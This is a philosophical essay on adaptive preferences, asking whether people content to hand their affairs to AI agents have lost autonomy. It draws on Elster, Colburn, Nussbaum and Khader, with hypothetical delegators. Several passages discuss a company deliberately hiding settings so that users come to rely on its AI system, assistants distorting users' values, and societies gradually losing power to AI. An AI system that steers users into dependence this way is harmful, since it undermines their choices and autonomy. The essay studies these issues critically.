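Elster cares most about the contrast with character planning, because he sees nothing wrong with people deliberately fitting their wants to what is possible for them, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He thinks people who do this also tend to be happier. A man in a mediocre marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or he can learn to appreciate his wife. Both reduce his frustration, but appreciating his wife also gives him something to enjoy.

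Elster condemns manipulation outright, but doubts that it explains much resignation in history. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that rulers can't simply set out to make their subjects content with little. The subjects' contentment benefits the rulers, but it arises because the subjects find frustration hard to bear. A software company is in a better position than a Roman emperor, because it can keep whichever version of its product people rely on most. If it does, the benefit to the company helps explain why its users want what they want. Carla's contentment may have the kind of explanation that Elster found implausible for the ancient world.

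### Elster's tests

Outsiders can seldom watch a preference form, so Elster looks for signs that a preference is adaptive. The first is reversibility. He discusses a farm worker who doesn't want to move to the city, moves anyway, and comes to prefer it. If the worker would prefer the country again after returning to it, his wants were just following his circumstances. If he would still prefer the city, he has probably learned something. Elster treats reversibility as a guide rather than proof, because some addictions are irreversible too, and people can lose a learned preference in other ways.

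It would suggest adaptation if Ben took his affairs back for a while, then delegated again, and came to prefer each arrangement while he was in it. Ana could conceivably fail the same test, because her yearly review doesn't include a period of managing alone.

Another test looks for a reversal in how someone ranks the same two options. Write x P₁ y for "she prefers x to y when she has the first set of options," and P₂ for her preferences when she has the second set. Elster's condition is that there should be no x and y such that

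x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A person may become indifferent between two options she used to rank, or begin to rank two she was indifferent between. But a fox who has given up on grapes has no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In Elster's grimmer example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

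Suppose Ben used to prefer comparing insurance policies himself to leaving it to a broker, but now that an AI system is available, he prefers the broker to doing it himself. The system's arrival gave him no reason to reverse his ranking of the other two options, so he seems to fail the test. But he is also out of practice, so comparing policies would take him longer than it used to and probably turn out worse. Since that option is no longer quite the same, we can conclude that he fails the test only if he regains his skill and still prefers the broker.

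Elster's third test is whether a person is free both to do what she wants and not to do it. If she is, and knows she is, then necessity can't have shaped the want. She must know it because people can resign themselves to limits that exist only in their minds. Elster points out that passing this test rules out only sour grapes, so the want could still have some other disreputable cause.

### The delegator can still reach the grapes

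Ana easily passes the freedom test because she knows she could take everything back. Unlike the hardship behind many standard examples of adaptive preferences, an AI system adds an option without removing the old ones, so most contented delegators would have passed the test when they began. The fox's story therefore doesn't fit them as it stands.

Sour grapes might explain why Ben doesn't want to stop delegating, but it can't explain why he started, because he could still pay his bills himself when he handed them over. Running his affairs as well as he once did may now take months of effort, or he may believe that it would. If that bothered him, he could make himself feel better by deciding that running them himself was never worth doing.

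Whether Ben passes the test today depends on what counts as freedom. He is allowed to take everything back but may lack the skill to do it well. Elster mentions the difference between formal freedom and real ability, but says he can't discuss it in the essay. If freedom requires ability, Ben may fail. Carla may fail because, if her company hid the settings that would let her choose for herself, she may not realize that she still can.

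Elster's account is also unclear about what people adapt to. He notes that it may be more natural to say that preferences adapt to a person's actual situation than to the options open to her, but he thinks the difference is only conceptual. That is reasonable for the farm worker, since moving to the city puts farm life out of reach. The difference matters for a delegator, because she can be used to one arrangement while the other stays open. If people can adapt to a situation they are free to leave, Ben's contentment may be adaptive even though he passes the freedom test. If they can't, Elster's theory explains little about the early years of delegation, when preferences change mainly through habit and convenience.

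### Colburn's criticisms and his repair

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy but thinks he fails to explain why. Elster doesn't define autonomy. He calls it "a mere residual," meaning whatever is left after setting aside wants with suspect causes. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need some idea of autonomy to tell which causes are suspect.

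His other criticism is that Elster never draws a clear line between sour grapes and character planning. In both cases people adjust their wants to their possibilities. Colburn finds three ways of drawing the line in Elster's work and rejects all of them:

- **Sour grapes is a purely causal process.** But deliberate planning has causes too.
- **Sour grapes is unconscious.** But so is the onset of hunger or sleepiness, and neither threatens anyone's autonomy.
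- **In character planning, a want about what to want does the shaping.** This resembles hierarchical theories of autonomy, which give such higher-order wants authority over the rest. But Colburn takes up Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to be obedient, and who therefore disapproves of her own reluctance to wash the dishes. Her wish to be obedient could itself be a case of sour grapes.

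To repair the account, Colburn first defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself if she meets two conditions. The endorsement condition is that if she reflected on what to pursue in life, she would judge some things valuable. The independence condition is that her reflection is, or would be, free from influences that would make the decision less her own.

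A person can meet the endorsement condition without actually going through the reflection. Colburn imagines a talented geneticist and pianist who ends up looking for a cure for cancer without ever having weighed it against a career in music. She meets the condition if she could explain her choice when asked. Delegators can meet it in the same way, even though most of them have never considered whether they value control over their electricity contract.

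The independence condition rules out, at a minimum, covert influence. A preference has a covert explanation when that explanation would no longer be the right one if the person knew of it. In an example Colburn borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. At the interval, people want ice cream and suppose that they want it because it is nice.

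If an usher tells one of them about the advertisements, she might lose interest in the ice cream. She might still crave it but wish she didn't, which makes the craving more like an addict's. Or she might find her own reasons for wanting it, perhaps because the room is hot. In each case, she no longer has a preference that she sincerely accepts as hers and that the advertisement alone explains. Likewise, the fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

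Colburn uses covertness to distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning. Someone who plans her character knows why her wants are changing, so the explanation isn't covert. Hunger is unconscious in origin, but its explanation isn't covert either, because a person who understands exactly how hunger works still wants to eat. Colburn claims only that a preference with a covert explanation can't be independent. He leaves open whether other influences can also undermine independence, and he admits that the repair will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently.

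### Would their reasons survive being seen?

Ben says he never liked deciding, but he may have liked it and, without realizing it, revised his memory to reduce cognitive dissonance. If he then read old messages in which he boasted about the insurance deal he had found, it would be hard for him to keep saying "never." Such a false memory would be closer to what Elster calls wishful thinking than to a change in what Ben wants, because it is a belief about his past.

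Ben's preference for delegating is covert only if it rests on the false memory. He might read the messages and say that he enjoyed it then but would rather have his evenings free now. In that case, his preference doesn't depend on the memory. Or he might feel that he had talked himself out of something he cared about, which would suggest that it did. His friends can't tell which is true from his answer to a casual question, and he may not be able to tell either until he sees the messages.

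Drifting into an arrangement doesn't make it covert either. The plainest explanation of Ben's situation is inertia. He can accept that explanation without embarrassment, and it remains true after he does. Under Colburn's account, then, inertia is no more objectionable than hunger, though someone might still think that people should take a more active part in deciding how to live.

When "the AI does it better" is someone's real reason for delegating, they can recognize it as their reason and still find it convincing. Ana compared the results and can check them again, and knowing that they persuaded her doesn't make them less persuasive. Even Ben could truthfully say that the AI does it better, and add that this is partly because he has become worse at it, which may be a pity but isn't hidden from him.

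A true belief can still serve as an excuse. Elster observes that someone may have good evidence for a belief and yet hold it out of wishful thinking, so that she would have held it without the evidence. One could test whether a delegator relies on a system because it performs well by asking what she would do if it performed worse. Suppose it began to overpay her bills, and she was still able to take them over. If she noticed but kept delegating and saying that it did better than she would, something other than its performance must explain why.

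Carla says that she delegates because it suits her. An observer with access to the company's records would say that she delegates because the company made choosing tiresome, and her own explanation leaves out this most important fact. But under Colburn's definition, an influence is covert only if it also depends on the person's ignorance, and some steering works even on people who know about it. In a 2015 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues found that the preselected answers on a hypothetical form about end-of-life care still influenced people who had been told about them. If Carla knew why the settings were hard to find and still couldn't be bothered to look for them, Colburn's definition would not count that influence as covert.

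It would be odd if a company could escape criticism because its methods were strong enough to survive disclosure. Colburn allows for other threats to independence, so he can avoid this result, but he would have to say what those threats are. He can't simply say that another party caused the preference. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) rejects that test because it would condemn his liking for Handel if a friend had lent him a recording hoping to get him hooked.

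In the later essay, Colburn also argues that satisfying a preference contributes to a person's well-being only if the preference has no covert explanation. He imagines a woman who stops wanting to run her company because sexism at work has led her to lower her ambitions. She sincerely prefers a lesser job, but getting it may not make her life go better. If Carla's wish to delegate also has a covert explanation, satisfying it does not in itself add to her well-being. Having her bills paid still adds to it, because she wanted that before she had the system.

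### Preferences that survive reflection

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that a covert origin is enough to make something wrong with a preference. He separates the causes of a preference from the reasons that justify it. The advertisement may have caused a woman to want ice cream, but she can learn this and still want it for good reasons. Bruckner also distinguishes what produced a preference from what sustains it. This helps with delegation, because what leads a person to start delegating may be quite different from what keeps them delegating ten years later.

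For Colburn, too, the explanation changes once the woman knows about the advertisement. He and Bruckner disagree mostly about people who haven't found out where their preferences came from. If Carla's preference is covert, Colburn's definition implies that she lacks independence now, whatever she would say later. Bruckner thinks it matters whether she would repudiate the preference if she learned its origin, and he reads Colburn as sympathetic to adding such a condition. The two would often agree if Colburn added it.

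Bruckner defends preferences that people formed by adjusting to their options, as long as those people would endorse the preferences on reflection. He says they have to consider how they came to have the preference as well as what they prefer. This seems fairer than treating every adjustment as a defect, since plenty of people love a town they moved to only because they couldn't afford the one they wanted.

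Ana does well by this standard. She knows how she came to delegate, and she has considered whether she wants to continue. Ben has thought a little about whether he likes delegating and hardly at all about how he came to do it. He could probably work that out from his own records, and if he still approved afterward, Bruckner would not object. Carla can't work out by herself how she came to delegate, because the facts she needs are in her company's files. Dev raises a different problem because he had no earlier wishes to give up.

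The standard is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how much reflection is enough. Ben's answer to his friends shows too little, but requiring full knowledge of every alternative would be far too much, since hardly anyone chooses a career or a spouse that way. A person also has to reflect using the values she has now. After a few years, Carla may regard ease as the main thing in life and feel grateful when she learns what the company did. Her approval would then depend partly on the influence she was supposed to be judging.

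A sensible minimum would rise with how much a person has handed over. For a single flight, a moment's thought is enough. Someone who has handed over most of her life should at least know how the arrangement came about, including anything its makers did to encourage it, and should have managed without it recently enough to know what she is turning down. Ana meets the first requirement but may stop meeting the second as her memory of managing alone gets older. She could fix this by taking her affairs back every few years, but doing so more often would help only up to a point. Elster considered a similar policy in which people would grow up spending every second year in the countryside. He thought they would choose better between town and country but have "less substance as persons."

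## Adapting to convenience and adapting to deprivation

Philosophers usually illustrate adaptive preferences with people who had very little. One example would be a waitress who once wanted to be a nurse, could never afford the training, and no longer wants to be one. Ben has also stopped wanting something, but he gave it up for convenience.

| | The waitress | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Nursing was out of her reach | The AI system gave him an extra one |
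| Gain | She no longer feels frustrated | He has free evenings and his finances are in order |
| Oppression | Perhaps, if her wages or the fees are unfair | None |
| Way back | Someone would have to pay for the training | He could start tomorrow, though he would do it badly |
| Complaint, if fully informed | Likely, if people like her could have had grants | Less likely |

The strongest defense of Ben's preference is that he gained free evenings, which he would have even if he still missed managing his money. The waitress, by contrast, feels better only because her wants changed. Ben also had an extra option, so sour grapes can't explain why he started. But he may still have lost something.

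Without an oppressor, the criticism needs a different basis. If unfair wages kept the waitress out of nursing, someone owes her a remedy, even if she is content. Nobody owes Ben a remedy, but people can lose things without being wronged, as when friends move to different cities and drift apart. A critic can still think Ben's life lacks something without calling it an injustice. Carla's company can't defend itself by saying that nobody wronged her, because it steered her.

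The last row of the table is harder to interpret. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) distinguishes a real change in what someone wants from resignation, in which she wants the same things but has learned that nothing she does helps, or that her wants don't count. He thinks many well-known cases of deprivation involve resignation. If the waitress is resigned, hearing about the grants may bring out a wish she never lost. Ben may have no such wish, in which case he is less likely to have a suppressed complaint, but his wants have changed more than hers.

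### The case for harmless adaptation

Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person adapts this way when she gives up a want because it was unlikely to make her happy in her situation. She might have had little chance of getting what she wanted, or getting it might have required her to give up too much. Keeping the want would have brought disappointment and worry, and taken time from things she could achieve. Unlike the fox with the grapes, she doesn't need to believe anything false about what she wanted.

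Breakey also argues that this kind of adaptation can make people more autonomous, because someone who wants only what she can get for herself gives others less power over her. This argument doesn't apply as well to delegators like Ben, who no longer wants to manage his own money but still wants it managed well. The company that runs his AI system could stop doing that.

People have given up many skills that few of them miss, such as making soap and doing long division by hand. A society can also keep a skill in reserve without everyone learning it. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation.

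*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) develops this argument by considering autonomy within one domain at a time, such as coding or medicine. On its account, a person has autonomy in a domain if she can make competent judgments there and the values that guide her are her own. A programmer who works with an AI assistant for years may lose some of her ability to write code alone. That may not be a problem if she and the assistant now produce better code than she used to write by herself. She depends on technology for one task, but is better able to achieve the goals that the task serves.

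Buijsman and colleagues believe it is much worse to lose autonomy in making decisions, or control over one's values. They offer this as a belief, but there is a good reason for it. The programmer's exchange is worthwhile by standards she held before and still holds. If her standards had changed as well, she would have no constant standard by which to judge it.

She also still has aims beyond the task. Ben can say that he stopped comparing insurance policies so that he could see more of his friends. If he also let the system decide how he spent his evenings, he would find it harder to name a higher aim that delegation served, other than having a pleasant life.

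The programmer's exchange also depends on her noticing when the assistant makes mistakes. People can see when a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to spot when a patient hasn't held their breath for a scan. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems usually give no such warning. If the programmer can no longer judge code herself, she may not notice when the assistant is no longer worth relying on.

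There may be a limit to how far people can adapt. Breakey observes that people adapt to many grim circumstances but tend to become resigned when they are powerless over most of their lives, which he takes as a hint that everyone needs control over some part of life. Contented delegators look like a counterexample, since they control little and seem happy. The people Breakey has in mind were both powerless and living in bad conditions, so their resignation doesn't show how people would respond to having no control while everything went well.

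### How the way back can close

So far, Ben has been free to take his affairs back if he puts in the effort. Other people's actions could change that, even if nobody wants to take the option away from him.

Suppose a town's only bank branch has 1,000 customers. The bank can afford to open the branch five days a week if at least 600 people use it, and three days if at least 400 do. The bank then offers an AI agent that handles payments, loans and disputes. Half of the customers prefer the agent and switch to it. With 500 users left, the bank opens the branch only three days a week. Another 150 people, who preferred the branch when it was open five days a week, now find it too inconvenient and switch. That leaves 350, so the bank closes the branch.

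The 650 people who switched did so freely, but 500 of the town's 1,000 customers preferred the branch as it used to be. Those 500 could have kept it open five days a week by each bringing the bank a fifth more revenue. If they would gladly have paid that, the town lost something people wanted enough to pay for; otherwise, it is hard to argue that the bank should have kept it open at its own expense.

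Even people who preferred the agent may have lost something. Ana would like to be able to deal with a person if her system fails, but she contributes nothing to the branch's upkeep while she isn't using it. The economist Burton Weisbrod described this problem in 1964, using the example of a national park that people might want to visit someday. They may value the option, but the park can't charge them for it unless they come.

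Once nearly everyone has an agent, the bank may write its forms for software and stop training staff to explain a mortgage. It may give customers only an hour to dispute a charge, because agents can respond that quickly. Human experts may also become less useful. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which financial professionals reported that the more they relied on AI, the less they knew about their customers and about how to work without it. By then, Ana's skill at managing money would be of limited use to her.

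Reopening the branch would require a building, trained staff and enough customers at the same time. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that technology choices often become hard to reverse because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate, even when the technology isn't the best available.

Ben's situation is now much more like the waitress's. He can no longer bank for himself, so he would fail Elster's test of whether a person is free to do otherwise. But the closure can't explain why he became content, because he was content before it happened. It better explains the change of mind in someone who fought to keep the branch and, a few years later, says it was never any good.

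Breakey's argument also gives a reason not to use Ben's contentment to justify the closure. Breakey thinks others should respect an adapted preference when it concerns the person's own life, but that it is a poor guide to what opportunities other people should have. The preference made sense because of the person's circumstances, which others may not share. Ben's lack of interest in the branch is a reason not to make him use it, but it doesn't show that his neighbors or their children don't need one.

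Something similar has already happened without AI agents. According to the consumer group Which?, British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015, a period when many customers moved online. Sometimes people resist successfully. In 2022 Carlos San Juan, a 78-year-old retired doctor in Spain, collected more than 600,000 signatures under the slogan "I'm old, not an idiot," asking banks to serve people in person. The main banks agreed to extend their counter hours.

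### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process in whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, for example, and a government that relies on income tax needs citizens who earn money. If AI replaces most human labor and thinking, this dependence weakens, and people may become less able to control these systems by voting and buying.

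Losing influence in one area also contributes to losing it in others. People who lose economic power have less influence over politics, and governments may then do less to protect their economic interests. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and no person plans the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and might lead to human extinction.

People could also lose the institutions that prepare them to act for themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice and covers risks from AI, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud suggested that investors would see little point in funding universities once machines offered a better return than educated people.

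Sharma and colleagues, who studied people's conversations with Claude, expect an intermediate stage in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone, before AI systems compete with humans directly. If the assistants distort the values people express through their work, important work could drift away from what people care about while people are still involved in it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. The closure of a bank branch doesn't meet that standard, since a legislature could require banks to provide one. Ordinary delegation doesn't meet it either, because people who delegate decisions often keep the ability to change the rules. But many reasonable decisions to delegate could together weaken the institutions that people use to challenge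 decisions. People might then keep their formal authority but be unable to do much with it.

Critics doubt that everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that people who own capital would still earn income from it after wages disappeared, and that people could tax AI systems' earnings. The more likely danger, on this view, is that a few people would end up with most of the power. The notes estimate that either this or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to systems that reliably do what people want. Ben probably wouldn't be one of the few, so he would still be likely to lose power.

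They also question whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, because people can be selfish and incompetent. If a well-designed system would decide better, refusing to let it might be a serious mistake. Whether people make the decisions themselves doesn't matter in this argument, just as it doesn't in the argument that someone who is content to delegate has lost nothing.

The notes also suggest that people will see others doing badly because of manipulative AI and will copy those who are flourishing instead. That might protect people from addictive entertainment. But the argument could count against the notes when applied to delegation, because contented delegators seem to be flourishing, and copying them would spread delegation further.

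Other objections rely on people noticing the problem and resisting. One argument in the notes is that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. Jedlička similarly argues that scenarios like this one include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes in creative industries over the use of AI. He also mentions reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. He expects countries to take different paths, which would make a worldwide loss of influence less likely.

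The Spanish petition is an example of the resistance he means. But the textile workers feared for their livelihoods, and people feel reactance only when they value the freedom at stake. People who are content to delegate no longer value that freedom much. As more people adapt, fewer will complain, so resistance would need to come early or from people who still want to decide for themselves.

### Tocqueville's mild power

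In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville worried that people might not resist a power that took good care of them. He imagined a government that keeps its citizens safe, helps them enjoy themselves and manages their main concerns, and he asked what was left but to spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living." Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this government would keep its citizens in childhood. It would rarely force them to do anything, but it would weaken their will by leaving them few occasions to use it.

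He didn't think elections would solve the problem. Citizens would console themselves that they had chosen their guardians, and would become dependent again as soon as they had voted. He also doubted that people who had stopped running their own affairs would be good at choosing who should run them. The same doubt could apply to Ana's yearly review.

Tocqueville was describing a single state, whereas people can choose among competing AI agents and instruct each one. This makes it less likely that one power will control everyone. But he also worried about what happens to people who stop deciding for themselves, and that worry applies no matter who decides for them. He suggested that freedom matters more in small things than in great ones, because people face small decisions every day and so keep using their judgment. If he was right, routine tasks may be less safe to hand over than the example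 of the programmer suggests.

Some small decisions may be better practice than others, though. Tocqueville admired the local governments, associations and juries in which Americans settled matters together. Someone who lets an AI system handle her insurance and spends the time she saves on the town council may get more practice at governing herself than someone who spends that time filling in the forms.

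## The capability approach: what a delegator can still do

Tocqueville worried less about whether people under a mild power would be happy than about what they would become unable to do. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a general theory, the capability approach, on a similar concern. They assess how well people are doing by asking what those people are able to do and be, rather than how satisfied they feel.

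### Why Sen and Nussbaum distrust reported satisfaction

Sen drew on a 1944 survey of an area near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Nussbaum (2000) recounts in *Women and Human Development* that only 2.5 percent of widows called their health "ill" or "indifferent," compared with nearly half of widowers, although the widows tended to have worse health and nutrition. A government that spent its money where people complained most would have treated the widowers first.

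Nussbaum found something similar in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. The women she talked to were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. Before a government program encouraged them to think about their situation, they hadn't considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterward they protected their food from flies and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were also much more discontented, but they were proud of the changes and didn't want to go back. If the program were judged only by their satisfaction, it might seem to have done harm.

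Another of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but believed a wife had to put up with them. She later came to think that her husband was violating her rights. She left him, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Nussbaum distinguishes two steps in such a change, first seeing that one's situation is bad and then seeing that one has a right to something better. Vasanti had taken the first step long before she left, while the women in Andhra Pradesh had taken neither.

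Contented delegators aren't much like any of these women. Vasanti was never content, and the villagers were wrong about a fact that a doctor could have told them, whereas Ben isn't wrong about his bank balance. He is more like the privileged people Nussbaum mentions in passing, who get used to being looked after and may become unusually discontented when whoever looks after them is away. If Ben's system failed for a day, his fury would be a poor guide to how badly off he was, and his contentment during the rest of the year might be just as poor a guide.

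Sen's cases of adaptation include women who don't want something they have never had, and Elster's narrower definition leaves them out. Nussbaum doesn't object to adaptation as such. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks people are usually better off for dropping such hopes. To tell a harmful adaptation from a sensible one, she thinks we need an account of what people are entitled to, and studying how their wants formed won't provide it. For delegation, the question is whether running one's own affairs is something people are entitled to, like clean water, or an ambition they can sensibly drop, like singing opera.

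### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person does or is, and a capability is the real opportunity to do or be it. Sen's standard illustration is the difference between fasting and starving. A monk on a fast and a man in a famine both go without food, but only the monk could eat. Forcing him to eat would show him no respect. Nussbaum argues that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them.

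This seems to favor contented delegators, who might say they are fasting. Whether they are right depends on what "could" means. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) uses reading to illustrate Nussbaum's three levels of capability. Nearly every child is born able to learn to read, which is a basic capability. A child who has learned to read has an internal capability. She has the full or "combined" capability only if she also has books and, Terlazzo adds, time to read them.

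Ben was born able to learn to manage money, and he once had the skill. To manage it himself again, he also needs a bank that will deal with him in person. Invented figures illustrate how much the delegators differ in what they would need to resume handling their own affairs.

| | What resuming would take | Cost | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her records and a few evenings | Very little | A week |
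| Ben | Practice, with some mistakes | About $500 in late fees and bad deals | Six months |
| Carla | Finding the hidden settings, then practice | About the same as Ben | Six months after she finds them |
| Ben, if the bank closes its branch | A bank that still serves people | More than he could pay alone | Perhaps never |

There is no general rule for how easy or quick an option must be to count as a capability. Six months is soon enough if Ben wants to change how he lives, but too late if his system fails the day before his rent is due. He is a bit like someone who has fasted so long that he has to start eating again slowly. It makes more sense to ask which tasks a person could take back, and by when, than whether she has a single capability to run her life.

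Ben's case also differs from fasting because he never made a decision about the whole arrangement. The monk has decided not to eat, but a man who gets absorbed in his work and forgets lunch is neither starving nor fasting. Ana, unlike Ben, decided to delegate and decides again every year.

An observer may think Carla made a decision when she didn't. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by Ingrid Robeyns, describes how this happens. A person may have an option but believe that she doesn't, or that she shouldn't take it. Anyone who looks only at her capabilities will then treat her failure to use one as a free choice. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that followed people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, whether they did so depended heavily on earlier disadvantage. Researchers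 could look for a similar pattern among delegators. If people whose systems encourage reliance take back their affairs much less often than others who are equally free to do so, differences in taste probably don't explain the gap.

Sen's distinction between control and effective power, made in lectures published in 1985, supports the claim that delegators keep more than the ability to resume managing their affairs. A person can have effective power over a result if others bring it about because she would have chosen it, as when a doctor gives an unconscious patient the treatment she would have wanted. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, likewise counts someone who gets around in a wheelchair as having the capability for mobility. By this reasoning, Ben still has effective power over his money, because his system does what he would want.

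That reply works as long as he would want something in particular regardless of what the system did. The doctor follows values the patient already had, but Carla's system helped produce hers. A wheelchair also goes where its user steers it, while an AI agent may choose the destination.

### Whether practical reason can go unused

Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes life, bodily health and play. Another, "control over one's environment", covers taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others. Nussbaum gave property a larger place on the list after women in India told her how much they cared about owning land in their own names. Someone who delegates nearly everything can still vote, own a house and apply for a job. Just losing track of her electricity bill wouldn't take away her power over these matters, but she could lose real power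 over them if an agent made all her decisions about them.

Practical reason is more relevant. Nussbaum defines it as the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on planning one's life. She thinks all the other capabilities involve it, since an option is worth little to someone who can't consider whether to take it. The fasting monk leaves his ability to eat unused, but this is a choice only because he is using his practical reason.

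This might suggest that the ability to decide exists only while people exercise it. A weaker claim is that the ability fades without use. Nussbaum cites John Stuart Mill's view that mental powers, like physical ones, develop only through use, and that without liberty they are "withered and starved." If fading is the only problem, occasional practice may be enough. American pilots, for example, may carry passengers only if they have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Ana's yearly review gives her some practice in thinking about how she wants to live, though not in comparing mortgages.

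Terlazzo's discussion supports the stronger claim that a person may have to value some capabilities to have them. She imagines someone raised to think only of her own interests. This person may meet plenty of people to care about and still be unable to care, because she sees no value in caring. If running one's own life is a capability of this kind, contented delegators lack it, however skilled they are.

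But that goes too far. A retired bookkeeper who thinks tax forms are a waste of life can still fill one in. Caring about others does require valuing them, because valuing them is part of caring. Practical reason may be similar, since someone who didn't mind how her life went could hardly plan it. But contented delegators do mind how their lives go; they just don't want the work of managing them. So people can leave skills such as budgeting unused as long as they can recover them in time, but someone who goes years without thinking about what she wants from life can't be said to be choosing how she lives.

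Nussbaum also offers a way to test whether managing daily affairs belongs on the list. Women who learn to read don't want to return to illiteracy, and she takes this as a sign that literacy is more than a matter of habit. She is less confident about another item, living in a good relationship with animals and nature, because people seem to get used to life with or without it. Ana, Ben and Carla all ran their own affairs and then gave that up without regret. If many people did the same, then by Nussbaum's reasoning we would be less confident that managing one's own affairs is a central capability.

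She answers a similar challenge about women who return to traditional lives by arguing that they have changed what they do but seldom want to take the choice away from everyone. Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil, yet she fiercely opposed a campaign to make it compulsory. We can similarly ask delegators whether they would abolish the option of managing without AI. Ana wouldn't, because she wants to be able to deal with a person if her system fails, but Ben may not have thought about it.

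The list can also change. Begon argues that people's entitlements depend on what they can reasonably expect, so nobody in the sixteenth century had a claim to modern standards of health. Her examples involve rising expectations, but the same reasoning might remove something from the list. If AI systems became as dependable as tap water, a person who couldn't compare insurance policies might not lack anything important.

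### Khader's three conditions

The philosopher Serene Khader shares Nussbaum's view that we can't identify a harmful adaptation without some idea of what is good for people. According to a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference "inappropriately adaptive" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that weren't conducive to basic flourishing.
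3. We believe that she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

| Condition | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with basic flourishing | No | Only if basic flourishing includes being able to run one's life | Same as Ben |
| Formed in poor conditions | No | No, unless comfort itself is a poor condition | Arguably, because of the steering |
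| Open to change | Unlikely, since she has already examined it | Possibly | Possibly, if she learned what the company did |

Khader keeps her idea of basic flourishing vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can accept it. All three delegators have enough money and food and are in good health. Their preferences could fail the first condition only if basic flourishing includes being able to run one's own life, which is the point in dispute. Even then, Ana's preference would pass because she has kept that ability.

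The second condition is hard to apply to people who live in comfort. Khader was writing mainly about poor and oppressed women in the global South. But comfort doesn't rule out poor conditions. Nora, in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), has a pleasant home, but her husband treats her like a child and she can't legally borrow money without his consent. Her conditions are poor because of what other people keep her from doing.

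Nobody kept Ben from doing anything. If his comfort counted as bad for him because it gave him so few occasions to decide, the condition would apply to almost anyone with rich parents or a good secretary, and it would no longer help pick out the people whose situation calls for a public response. Carla fits the condition better, because her company deliberately made choosing tiresome. Her circumstances were good in general but poor in that one respect, which should be enough if that respect matters to basic flourishing. That question brings back the dispute about the first condition.

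Khader words the third condition differently elsewhere in the book. In the version that Robeyns quotes, we must think that the person wouldn't have formed the preference in good conditions. Ben can't meet that version, because he did form his in good conditions. But he might change his mind after some months of practice, which would satisfy the other wording. The two wordings could also give different results for Carla. She might have come to delegate even with an honest system, as Ana did, and still turn against the arrangement when she found out how it came about.

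So none of the three clearly has an inappropriately adaptive preference, though Carla comes closest. Ben may still have lost something, because Khader is concerned only with when public institutions should try to change people's preferences.

She also warns against three mistakes that would be easy to make about delegators. One is to treat a lack of options as a state of mind. A woman may seem devoted to her AI agent when she uses it only because her bank has shut its branch. Another is to misread a trade-off, for instance by thinking a father doesn't care about money when he gave up his bookkeeping to spend the evenings with his children. The third is to mistake a different way of life for a deprived one. In some families one relative has always handled everyone's money, and someone who prizes self-reliance may see that as a deficiency even though the family doesn't.

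The mistakes matter because nobody knows how common harmful adaptation is. Robeyns thinks it is real, but she cites David Clark's conclusion, from research on poverty and development, that the evidence for it is limited and hard to interpret.

### Perfectionism and respect

Nussbaum's list and Khader's idea of flourishing are both open to the charge of perfectionism, the view that certain things are good for people whatever they themselves think. Terlazzo develops the charge against Nussbaum by distinguishing two kinds of respect a government can show. "Primary recognition respect" means letting people live by their own convictions, which Nussbaum's approach allows because nobody has to use a capability. "Secondary recognition respect" means treating people as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo thinks a government fails to do this if it endorses a list of what makes a life fully human,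 because it is then telling people who disagree that they are wrong about their own lives.

A law that made Ben draw up his own budget would deny him the first kind of respect. A public campaign against lives like his would leave him free but deny him the second. A law that required banks to keep a counter open needn't deny him either kind, because its supporters can defend it by pointing out that some people want to use one.

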